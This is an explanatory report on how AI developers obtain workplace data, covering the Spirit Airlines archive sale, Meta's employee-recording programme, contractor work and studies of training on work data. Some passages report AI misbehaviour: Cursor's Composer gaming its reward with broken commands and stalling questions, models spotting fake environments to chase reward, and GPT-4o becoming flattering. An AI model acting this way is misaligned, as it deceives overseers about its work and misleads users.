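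Sellers reply that the company owns the records and that they remove personal details before delivery. Spirit guaranteed in its contract that it owned the records and had the authority to sell them, and SimpleClosure says it anonymises archives before they reach a buyer. Neither point addresses the concerns of people who object to their work being sold at all, even anonymised. Ownership may also be less clear than sellers suggest. Greg Ewing, a lawyer, called such data "legally radioactive".

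The Spirit sale put these arguments before a judge. The airline filed the auction result at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. the following Monday. The Association of Flight Attendants objected that the protections were written for customers, although most of the sensitive material was about employees. The contract excluded information that could reasonably be associated with a "consumer", and flight attendants using the airline's email system are not consumers. Hong (2026) reported in *‘Adding insult to injury’* that the union also feared someone could trace its members through the links between records.

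Sara Nelson, the union's president, said that Spirit still owed flight attendants pay for unused holiday and sick leave. "We did not and do not consent," she said in a statement published by the Communications Workers of America, to which the union belongs. The union's court filing asked for the removal of everything that could identify an employee, but it did not ask the judge to stop the sale.

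Google answered that it had no interest in personal information and would receive none. Alan Chapell, a privacy lawyer quoted by PPC Land, found this hard to reconcile with Google's position in two competition cases. In those cases, he wrote, Google was resisting orders to share search data with rivals by arguing that true anonymisation was nearly impossible.

Members of Congress (2026) wrote to the heads of Google and Spirit on 8 October. The 121 signatories argued that removing names does not make data anonymous, because AI systems can infer identities from patterns across large collections. They asked the companies to leave out, at a minimum, training records, timecards, payroll information and any emails or documents with information about flight attendants. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a brief against the sale on privacy grounds.

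Lawyers at Patterson Belknap argue in Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks* that the privacy safeguards in American bankruptcy law have gaps, particularly for employee information. The court appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, who recommended approving the sale. According to EconoTimes' *Google Wins $10 Million Bid for Spirit Airlines Data* (2026), her review covered the airline's 97 million customers but did not assess the risks to employees or to third parties, who would include suppliers that had written to Spirit.

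The unions negotiated protections that the law did not require. According to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, Google agreed to exclude health and medical data, results of alcohol and drug tests, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. An independent reviewer, chosen in collaboration with the union, will also check the processed data. According to Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*, the contractor must assess the risk that somebody could identify passengers or employees, and it cannot certify the data until the independent reviewer has examined that assessment. Google must keep the records confidential and may not try to identify anyone in them.

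The flight attendants withdrew their objection on the condition that the court's order matched these terms, and other unions dropped theirs too, as Law360's *Unions Drop Fight Over Spirit Data Sale To Google* reported. Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November. A day later, EconoTimes reported that the written order had not yet been issued and that nobody had confirmed the transfer.

The emails and Teams messages remain in the sale, so the unions won much less than the members of Congress had asked for. The August agreement also lets Google pass the data to others who accept the same ban on identifying people, and PPC Land found no limit on how many times the data can be passed on. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that each copy, licence or breach creates a new chance for someone to connect the records to people.

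Start-up employees have had no comparable hearing. A company that closes without going to bankruptcy court can sell its Slack archive privately, with no union or judge examining the terms. The archive may include messages from clients or, at a medical company, details about patients. Former employees may learn of the sale only if a founder tells a reporter.

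## Reports of developers recording employees and contractors at work

A developer can record people at their computers to capture the steps that an email archive leaves out. The best-documented case is at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, because many of the employees it recorded protested and some talked to reporters.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on its US employees' computers to collect training data for AI models. The software logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). It ran only in approved programs. Neowin's *Backlash forces Meta to scale back employee keystroke tracking plans* lists Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VSCode and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant,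 among them.

Meta told staff that its models were good at research and coding but still lacked basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman gave the same reason in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, saying that agents meant to help with everyday tasks need real examples of people doing them. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

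When employees asked whether they could opt out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that they could not do so on a work laptop. He advised people worried about Gmail not to check personal email at work.

In May, employees posted flyers in at least five US offices asking colleagues to sign a petition, as Bansal (2026) reported in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*. The *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that Meta stop collecting the data for AI training, arguing that the software would inevitably pick up social security numbers and health information. Its organisers also complained that executives could opt out and that nobody had shown them a completed privacy review, though Bosworth said the project had passed one. The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by early June.

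Meta then partly gave way, letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and allowing those who handled sensitive material to apply for an exemption. According to heise's *After protests*, Meta also said that it would summarise activity instead of recording the exact words typed, and that only a few engineers had access to the raw data.

That last assurance failed within weeks. Meta learned on 18 June that other employees could open the collected data, and its first fix did not work, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. An internal security notice on 22 June put the exposure at 45,000 database tables. These included private conversations, performance data and full prompts, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta suspended the programme the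 same day and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

By September the petition had more than 1,800 signatures and the programme was still on hold. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) found no further change by late October, so the programme was probably still suspended at the start of December. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

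### What a recording contains

A recording of computer work is a list of events in time order. If a manager moves a meeting to 15:00, the list might contain clicks on the meeting and the time field, the choice of the new time from a menu and a keystroke to save the change. During training, the model receives the screen as it looked before each event and learns to give a higher probability to the action the person took. This method, called behavioural cloning, works much like next-token prediction in pre-training, with actions in place of words.

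The list of recorded data does not include the manager's purpose. An agent at work starts from an instruction such as "move the budget meeting to three", so a developer has to add one to each recording, for example by having a model guess it from the clicks. Screenshots also matter, because a click's position means little without a picture of what was there, but Meta's software took them only occasionally. The path of the mouse is probably the least useful data, since most agents click a position directly without moving a pointer across the screen.

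Recordings show how people recover from mistakes, which published instructions leave out. A manager may pick the wrong meeting, notice, undo the change and try again, but nothing in the log marks the second attempt as the right one.

The recordings contain little text by the standards of pre-training, so their value would have to come from the actions they capture. Meta had about 80,000 employees in April. If half of them were in the United States and each typed 3,000 words a day, they would have produced about 6 billion tokens in the two months before the suspension. That is less than a fifth of the earlier guess for Spirit's emails and chats.

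It is also unclear how much developers need recordings of routine computer use. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.4 model completed 75 per cent of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday desktop work, while people completed 72.4 per cent. OpenAI does not disclose its training data and may have paid contractors for recordings, but nobody has reported that it recorded its whole workforce.

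### Other employers

Business Insider reported in July 2025 that xAI, the developer of Grok, had asked more than 200 employees to film themselves in conversation. The company wanted to teach its model to interpret facial expressions. Some employees refused.

More than 600 people laid off by Oracle, the business software company, signed a letter in April 2026 asking for better severance terms. Bansal reports that they say Oracle used them to train AI systems and then dismissed them. This does not establish that Oracle recorded their screens. Oracle did not respond to Bansal's questions.

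Some factories also record manual work. A packer at an Indian textile factory told NPR that managers had made her wear a camera three times without telling her that the footage would train robots (*These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs*, 2026).

The clearest limit on recording so far is legal. Meta left its European employees out of the programme because of privacy and labour rules there, according to Platformer. The public cases are a poor guide to how common recording is, because companies that considered recording their staff and decided against it have little reason to say so.

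### Work made to order

Most of the known spending goes on tasks that experts write for models. Each task comes with a marking guide that gives points for every item a good answer must contain. Another model usually marks the answers, and the score is

score = points earned ÷ points available.

An accountant might supply a spreadsheet in which one invoice appears twice. The scoring guide could give five points for removing the duplicate, three for the correct total and two for telling the client about the error. A model that corrects the spreadsheet but doesn't report the error scores 0.8. If the accountant had left out the last item, the same answer would score 1, and training would reward the model for correcting errors without reporting them.

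Writing such guides takes a lot of skilled labour. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 marking criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about ten for each.

Several companies recruit the experts. Mercor was worth $10 billion and Surge AI $25 billion at their latest valuations, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Handshake, a job site for students and recent graduates, started a similar business in 2025. Developers also run their own projects. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write the accompanying prompts.

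Trainers typically earn between $20 and $200 an hour, according to a 60 Minutes report that Token Runner cites. Mercor advertises $70 to $120 an hour for machine-learning experts. In 2025, contractors who rated answers for Google earned $18 to $22 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, documents low wages, unpaid training and sudden loss of access to work.

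Mercor says it pays out more than $2 million a day. At that rate, it pays out more than $700 million a year, about seven times the value of the deals in company data that Protege had handled by August. If the average rate is $100 an hour, which is a guess, Mercor is paying for 20,000 hours of work a day, or the full-time work of 2,500 people.

Demand has moved towards specialists. In September 2025 xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors, telling them by email that it no longer needed most generalists and would hire specialists faster. The State of AI reports that Meta moved about 6,500 of its own engineers and product managers into a unit that wrote coding puzzles its models could not solve. Employees called the transfer "the draft" because the alternative was to leave the company. Six weeks later Meta let them choose.

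Made-to-order work comes with a clear instruction and a way to tell a good result from a bad one, which a screen recording lacks. The person making it also knows what it will be used for. But the expert decides what to include, and may leave out the ambiguous requests and missing files that take up much of a real working day. Some contributors also have AI do the writing. In a 2023 experiment on Amazon's crowdworking site, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of workers had used a language model to summarise a text. Experts paid $150 an hour may be more careful, but they have a similar incentive to save time.

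### Files from earlier jobs

WIRED reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and Handshake were asking contractors to describe tasks from their current or past jobs and upload the files they had produced, such as Word documents, spreadsheets or code repositories, rather than summaries. OpenAI wanted to compare its agents with human professionals on the same tasks. Tasks used for this comparison are not necessarily used for training, though a company could use similar material for either purpose.

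Contractors were told to delete confidential and personal information before uploading their work, and were pointed to a ChatGPT tool for doing so. Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, told WIRED that a laboratory doing this was taking a great risk, because it relied on contractors to decide what was confidential. A consultant's slides usually belong to the consultant's employer or its client, neither of which has agreed to the upload. In the Spirit sale, by contrast, the owner agreed to the sale, but the employees who had written the messages objected.

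The suppliers can also leak data. Mercor confirmed in spring 2026 that it was among the companies affected by an attack on LiteLLM, an open-source program that many AI companies use. WIRED reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor afterwards.

### Customers' chats and coding sessions

Developers also collect work data from people who use their products. A session with a coding agent contains the user's request, the files, the agent's attempts, the test results and often a correction from the user. Because it contains the request, the session includes the purpose of the work, which a log of clicks leaves out.

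Whether a developer trains on a session depends mostly on the type of account. The table shows the terms companies have announced for some of the main products.

| Product | Personal accounts | Business accounts | Change in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | used unless the user opts out | not used by default | none major |
| Claude and Claude Code (Anthropic) | used if the user leaves the setting on | not used by default | began using personal chats and coding sessions in autumn 2025 |
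| Gemini app (Google) | used unless the user turns off saved activity | not used without permission | added a sample of uploaded files in September 2025 |
| Copilot (GitHub, owned by Microsoft) | used unless the user opts out | not used | began using personal accounts' sessions in April 2026 |

Anthropic's change was the sharpest reversal, because it had promised not to train on consumers' chats by default. It announced the new terms in August 2025 and gave existing users until 8 October to choose whether to allow training. The setting that allowed it was already switched on in the window where users made the choice. Anthropic keeps users' data for up to five years if they agree and for 30 days if they refuse.

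GitHub's new terms cover conversations, the code around the user's cursor, file names, project structure and which suggestions the user accepted. The maker of Cursor, a rival coding tool, reported in 2025 that training on which suggestions users accepted and rejected had raised the share they accepted. Such data may have been one reason SpaceX arranged in April 2026 to buy Cursor. Platformer quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who listed data among the things Cursor would bring to the deal.

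The standard terms for business accounts keep customers' sessions out of training. Some of these sessions, such as an insurer's staff handling claims, are closer to the work that developers want to automate than most personal chats are. This may be one reason developers buy archives and record their own staff. Some business material still enters the training data when employees use personal accounts for work.

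Learning from customers can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users often rate an answer highly because they like it, and they may not find out for weeks that it was wrong.

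### The arguments over recording

In 2024, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, was running the data supplier Scale AI. He said that a lack of data was the biggest obstacle to many of the abilities he wanted models to have, and that no store of valuable data for agents existed. That is a good argument for creating such data, and it fits the claim that public text does not teach long tasks, but it does not explain why Meta needed to include people who had not agreed to take part.

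Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained the recording in a meeting whose audio leaked, telling staff that models learn from watching very smart people and that Meta's employees were on average much more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. This is hard to reconcile with the official explanation, since almost any office worker can demonstrate how to use a dropdown menu. If Meta wanted its engineers' judgement, a log of clicks was a poor way to capture it, because most of their reasoning never appears on screen.

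Using volunteers would not have cost Meta much. Paying 1,000 office workers $50 an hour to record a 40-hour week would have cost $2 million, about what Mercor pays out in a day. The sample would have been smaller, but Meta could have chosen which jobs and programs to cover and asked people to say what they were trying to do.

The privacy objection proved correct when other employees gained access to the data. Meta also conceded much of the argument about consent when it said any new version would be optional. The petitioners pointed to California law, which gives employees the right to know what personal data their employer collects and to ask for it to be deleted. Those rights are harder to use once a developer has trained a model on the data, because nobody can simply delete one person's contribution from the model's parameters.

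The fear of replacement is harder to assess. Bosworth wrote in a memo that Meta was working towards agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. Meta laid off about a tenth of its workforce in May. According to a Reuters report quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the company had considered shrinking many teams by 60 per cent, through layoffs and transfers, and dropped plans for a second round of cuts in November. The recordings are very unlikely to have caused the May layoffs, which came a month after the programme started. They could contribute to later layoffs if the agents work.

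Paid experts face the same possibility, but they have agreed to the arrangement. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told 60 Minutes that human work was naturally evolving. On the same programme, the economist Daron Acemoglu replied that few people will hold such jobs compared with the number automation replaces.

### How being watched changes the work

People who know that software is recording them may work differently, which would make the data less like ordinary work. In 2011, the economists Steven Levitt and John List reanalysed the surviving data from lighting experiments at the Hawthorne factory near Chicago, where research in the 1920s had made famous the idea that workers produce more when they know they are being studied. They found at most slight signs of such an effect.

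At Meta, the more likely problem is that the recordings omit some work. Bosworth suggested that worried employees keep personal email off their work computers, and some may have moved other sensitive tasks to devices that Meta did not record. The 30-minute pauses are also meant to keep sensitive tasks out of the recordings. An agent trained on what remained would learn from many routine code reviews but few delicate conversations about pay or illness, although a personnel department would want it to handle both.

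The recordings may also show less human work than Meta expected, because its employees use AI for much of their work. The exposed tables included the prompts they had typed. Google said in April that AI generated 75 per cent of its new code. If Meta's engineers work in a similar way, recordings of them would mostly show people instructing a model and checking the result. That could help train an agent that supervises other agents, but it would teach little about writing code by hand.

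Meta could measure part of the distortion in its data by having its software log which program was open each time someone paused it. The company would then know which kinds of work were missing, but not what people had done on their phones instead.

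## Tests of whether work data makes models better at work

Newsroom America reported a lack of published tests in October 2026, and that still seems to be the case for the emails, chats and tickets that brokers sell. Two published comparisons come close to testing this kind of data. GitHub tried two kinds of record from its own programmers, and researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of Washington compared recordings of people using computers with recordings of an AI model using them.

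### Three ways to use work data

Behavioural cloning trains a model to imitate recorded steps. It requires a record of the steps in order, which an email archive rarely contains.

Records can also supply the practice tasks in training environments. Gizmodo gives the example of planning a birthday celebration for a coworker and, citing The Information, reports that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on such environments. The model does not have to copy what the original staff did, so the records only need to show the task and what counted as doing it well.

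A company can also let a model read its documents while the model works, which requires no training. A search program finds the relevant passages in the company's files and adds them to the model's input. An agent handling a refund might look up the airline's current limit this way, and the airline can change the limit by editing one document. This doesn't help the buyer of a defunct company's archive, because nobody needs Spirit's refund policy any more, so Google must want the archive for imitation or for practice tasks.

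### From an IT ticket to a training task

科创板日报 gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website, a problem recorded in a ticket, chat, email and code change. Turning these records into a training task requires an instruction, a starting state and a grading rule. The details that follow are invented.

Suppose the ticket reads "I haven't been able to log in to the staff website since this morning." In the chat, an engineer restarts the server, which helps for ten minutes. A colleague notices that everyone affected has a capital letter in their email address, and that the previous night's software release no longer treats capital and lowercase letters as the same. The code change converts every address to lowercase before checking it. The closing email tells the employee to try again with their old password, which still works.

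The ticket's text becomes the instruction. To set up the starting state, the developer restores the company's code as it stood just before the repair, runs a copy of the website and creates made-up accounts, ten of them with capital letters in the address. The model can read the chat only up to the point where the engineers found the cause, because otherwise it could copy the answer.

For grading, a program tries to log in to the ten accounts an hour after any restart, because the chat shows that restarting hides the fault for a while. The program also tries some wrong passwords and reruns the tests that the old code passed. A second model reads the reply to the employee and checks that it says the fault is repaired and does not ask for a new password. The score could be

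score = G × (0.7 × F + 0.3 × M)

where G is 1 if wrong passwords still fail and the old tests still pass, and 0 otherwise. F is the share of the ten accounts that can log in, and M is the share of the two requirements that the reply meets. A model that repairs nine accounts and meets one requirement scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. A model that switches off password checking lets in all ten accounts and scores zero.

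The code change helps the developer find the right starting point and write the login test, but the grader should not require the same code, because other repairs would work too. The developer gets the false repair from the chat, and somebody writing the task from scratch might not have thought of it.

Most tickets could not become tasks, because an archive may hold a program's code but not its database, its passwords or the outside services it relied on. Spirit's archive has 668,000 IT tickets. If one in a hundred could be rebuilt, Google would have about 6,700 tasks. Expert-made tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, so preparing these at the same rate would cost between $1.3 million and $13 million. The collection would still be larger than *GraphForge* (2026), which has 2,100 work tasks built from real files, and NexForge, a rival collection it lists, which has 5,600 tasks but no way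 of checking the answers.

### Finished records and recorded steps

When GitHub built a model to suggest a programmer's next edit, it found that the kind of record used for training mattered a lot. It first trained the model on its staff's pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting. This version did worse than a general model with no special training. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing.

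GitHub's explanation is that a pull request shows only the finished change and leaves out the order of the edits, any that the programmer abandoned, and nearly all the moments when the right thing was to leave the code alone. GitHub then recorded internal volunteers' editing sessions, and a model trained on these recordings was the first to beat the general models. A small set of good recordings also worked better than a larger, less carefully selected set.

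GitHub published no figures showing how large the difference was in these comparisons. The task also favours recordings, because predicting someone's next edit depends on how people work. A finished pull request could still be useful for a task like the login repair, where the developer only needs to know whether the final code works.

In the NVIDIA comparison, by contrast, training on human recordings made the model worse. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, trained copies of UI-TARS, an open model with 7 billion parameters that operates a computer by looking at screenshots. They trained one copy on AgentNet, a public collection of 22,500 recordings of people doing computer tasks, and others on recordings of Kimi-K2.5, an open Chinese model, carrying out tasks it had generated itself. They tested the copies on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks.

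| Training data | Parameter updates | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 26.3% |
| Recordings of people | 750 | 8–10% |
| Synthetic recordings | about 700 | 27.3% |
| Synthetic recordings, balanced across combinations of programs | about 700 | 30.9% |
| All 93,000 synthetic recordings | about 4,800 | 45.0% |

With roughly equal amounts of training, the synthetic recordings did little more than preserve the model's original ability. Most of the improvement came from using far more of them, and this larger supply is the main advantage of a method that needs no workers.

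The comparison is weaker evidence about human recordings in general, because the synthetic ones were much closer to the test. Nearly half of the synthetic recordings with a program label used LibreOffice, a free office suite, and another fifth involved several programs. These two categories dominate OSWorld. Some synthetic recordings also started from OSWorld's own example set-ups. About four fifths of the human recordings came from Windows and Mac computers, whereas the synthetic ones came from Linux. The human recordings were also shorter, averaging fewer than 20 steps compared with about 30, and Jung and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers made mistakes in them. Recordings of skilled employees using the programs in the test might have worked better.

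Jung and colleagues also used real work in the synthetic recordings. They loaded the desktops with 912 spreadsheets from Excel forums and about 10,000 presentations from Zenodo, a public research archive. They say that empty documents do not support difficult tasks. A company's files may therefore help developers make synthetic recordings even if nobody recorded the staff using them, although Jung and colleagues did not test their method without the real files.

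### Learning from users' reactions

Coding tools provide the best published figures for data from people at work. The maker of Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests the next piece of code, on which suggestions users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

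0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above a quarter. Training to increase this reward therefore teaches the model to keep quiet when a suggestion has less than a one-in-four chance. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's length, among other things.

The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the one before it, and users accepted a 28 per cent higher share of them, so they accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old model had a 25 per cent acceptance rate, which is a guess, users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions it showed and rejected 75. The new model would show 79, of which users would accept 25 and reject 54.

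GitHub's published results for its edit model can be treated the same way. The last column assumes that programmers gave each version the same number of chances to make a suggestion.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Share accepted | Number accepted (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

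Only GitHub's April release raised the number of accepted suggestions. The other releases mostly reduced interruptions to programmers, which is useful but not the same as writing more useful code. GitHub also changed its prompts and added synthetic data between releases, so the gains can't be attributed to any one kind of data.

Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These changes are small, but they might add up because the company can release a new version every five hours.

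The model also learned to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. At another point it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor's staff noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

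Jackson and colleagues prefer real users to simulated ones because a person is much harder to simulate than a computer. A model can also sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to get a higher reward, according to Federico Cassano of Cursor in an interview published as Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

A developer could not buy this kind of data in an archive, because the training method needs reactions to what the current version of the model did. The team behind Tab collects a new batch every hour and a half to two hours. An archive of old emails could still help a model judge which messages get results, because it shows how people responded to one another.

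### Adding closed text to a model

Two studies pre-trained models with additional text that web crawlers cannot freely copy, or with public text as a substitute for it. Neither study used a firm's internal documents.

The Norwegian government wanted to know how much authors and publishers contribute to language models so it could decide whether to compensate them. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on two collections of text. The smaller had 40 billion words and no books or newspapers under publishers' control, while the larger had 82 billion words and included them. Each model trained on 256 billion tokens, about three passes through the smaller collection and two through the larger.

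Across 28 tasks in Norwegian, the model trained with the publishers' text did 6.7 per cent better on average than the one trained without it. The researchers then continued training the weaker model on one kind of text at a time, and found that the kind of text mattered more than the amount. Nine billion words of newspapers raised its average score by 6.4 per cent, while 12 billion words of non-fiction books raised it by 3.2 per cent. Fiction lowered the average by 1.4 per cent, although it made the model's own writing more varied.

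The gain nearly vanished when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training one from scratch. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral's original training data was either so large that more text added little, or already included similar text. Training on about 5,000 written instructions also seemed to narrow the gap. Like the researchers with Mistral, a developer that buys company records already has a strong model. However, internal records overlap less with public text than newspapers do, so they may help more.

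FlexOlmo, a design from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, lets an organisation contribute to a model without handing over its data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner copies part of that model, trains the copy on its own records alongside a frozen original, and sends back only the new parameters. The frozen original keeps the copy compatible with other owners' copies. A small component called the router chooses which owners' additions to use for each token. Deleting an owner's addition removes the influence of its data.

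Shi and colleagues used seven public collections, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts, as substitutes for closed data from real owners. They trained each addition on 50 billion tokens, more than the 35 billion guessed for the Spirit archive. The table shows some of the scores and the average over all 31 tasks.

| Model | General knowledge | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
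| Public text only | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 42.4 |
| Further training on code alone | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 30.7 |
| Further training on Reddit alone | 56.1 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 30.7 |
| FlexOlmo with all seven additions | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 52.4 |

Ordinary further training on one collection improved the model on that collection's subject but made it much worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Training on Reddit posts, the data here closest to office chat, did not help with mathematics or code and lowered the average score by 12 points. FlexOlmo avoided most of the forgetting. About half of its average gain came from mathematics and code, which the public model could hardly do. A leading model has no such gaps in office work, so company records would probably add less to it.

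In a smaller trial with four collections, FlexOlmo, which keeps the collections apart, averaged 47.8. A model trained on the pooled data averaged 46.3 with the same computing and 51.5 with twice as much.

Sharing parameters instead of records still carries some privacy risk. Shi and colleagues gave FlexOlmo the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection and had it continue each one ten times. It reproduced 0.7 per cent of the documents almost word for word, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had never seen them. At that rate, someone who had the opening lines of Spirit's 100 million emails could recover 700,000 of them, though the rate for emails could be quite different. The researchers recommend differential privacy, a stricter training method, for sensitive data.

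An older case shows how quickly the advantage of specialised data can disappear. In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg published BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text. Most of that text came from the web, and only about 5 billion tokens came from Bloomberg's own writing. Within months, other researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4, a general model, correctly answered 69 per cent of the questions on one test about financial reports, compared with 43 per cent for BloombergGPT. The result shows that a developer can gain more from a better general model than from a specialised collection, but not that the financial text was useless, because GPT-4 was a much more capable model to begin with.

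### Practice in invented workplaces

If models learn as much from invented workplaces as from real ones, developers have little reason to buy company archives to build practice tasks. In *AgentMercury*, Jeong (2026) generated 4,783 business environments, covering 14 industries and 50 countries, without using company records. After reinforcement learning in these environments, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 15.7 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of business workflows, up from 12.3.

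The same training raised the model's score on a 2026 mathematics competition from 45.9 to 56.0. Practice in imaginary companies helped it more with mathematics than with business, which suggests that it learned to work through problems more carefully but learned little about how companies operate. Training on real records could have the same effect, so a developer whose model improved after such training would need to check whether practice on unrelated puzzles would improve it just as much.

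*Fara-1.5* (2026) tested whether training a model on copies of websites improves its performance on the real ones. The researchers built imitations of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub and trained a model on tasks in them. It did better on the real sites than an otherwise identical model without that training. The researchers conclude that tasks on copies can be a useful substitute for tasks that can't be collected on the open web.

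*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) is less favourable to generated data, arguing that it can contain artificial patterns that limit how far skills carry over. Its environment imitates a company's real workflows, with tasks ranging from finding information to long, multi-stage jobs. Models trained in it also improved on other tests. The researchers credit the variety and realism of the tasks, but a varied environment with no basis in real work might have done as well.

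Developers can also combine the two approaches. *MintAct* (2026) analysed large collections of real usage records to find which skills people need in their software, then had coding agents build practice programs for those skills. The records determine what the model practises, but the model doesn't need to be trained on customers' messages.

Public instructions are a strong alternative to recordings of staff. *OS-Wizard* (2026) describes a system that looks up manuals and tutorials for specialised scientific software while it explores the programs and records its own attempts. Training on 10,919 of these recordings raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score from 5.9 to 64.1 per cent on ScienceBoard, a test of scientific computer work on which people scored 59.8 per cent. With the training set limited to 10,000 samples, the method reached 36.5 per cent, compared with 13.0 and 18.9 per cent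 for two other ways of collecting recordings.

The result weakens the claim that public text cannot teach a model to carry out a job over many steps. A manual does not show those steps, but a model can read it, try the program and record the steps itself. This works best for software that anyone can install, and less well for a company's approval process, which has no public manual.

Tutorial videos are another public source. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes a model that infers the click or keystroke between two successive screens in a video, which turns the video into training steps. *T2T Technical Report* (2026) applies a similar idea to desktop, web and phone programs and reports more than a million training samples produced without human labelling. Such videos could replace some of the recordings Meta wanted from its staff, at least for skills such as using menus. But people who make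 tutorials usually cut out their mistakes, so the videos show less of how to recover from them.

Training a model for office work can also weaken some of its other abilities. *Cowork-Gym* (2026) measures this trade-off and compares ordinary imitation training with a gentler method in which the model learns from corrections to its own attempts.

### Scores on workplace tests

Leading models score from very low to very high on tests of realistic work, depending on what the test asks for. GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's document or spreadsheet with an experienced person's, without knowing which is which. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten the person in 83 per cent of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index uses complete freelance projects and counts only work that a client would accept. The best agent tested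 completed 2.5 per cent of the projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Both scores are older than the leading models at the end of 2026.

Newer tests cover the current leading models. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, reported that the best model scored 12 per cent on a benchmark of difficult professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. Later in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first. They criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy, and deliberately leave out government, property and insurance. Their benchmark therefore provides little evidence about the routine office work that company archives mostly contain.

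Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks are a narrow sample because they all came from one research organisation.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, added a private workplace test to its general index in September. The test consists of projects that would take several weeks, each with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the whole index, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second, five points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

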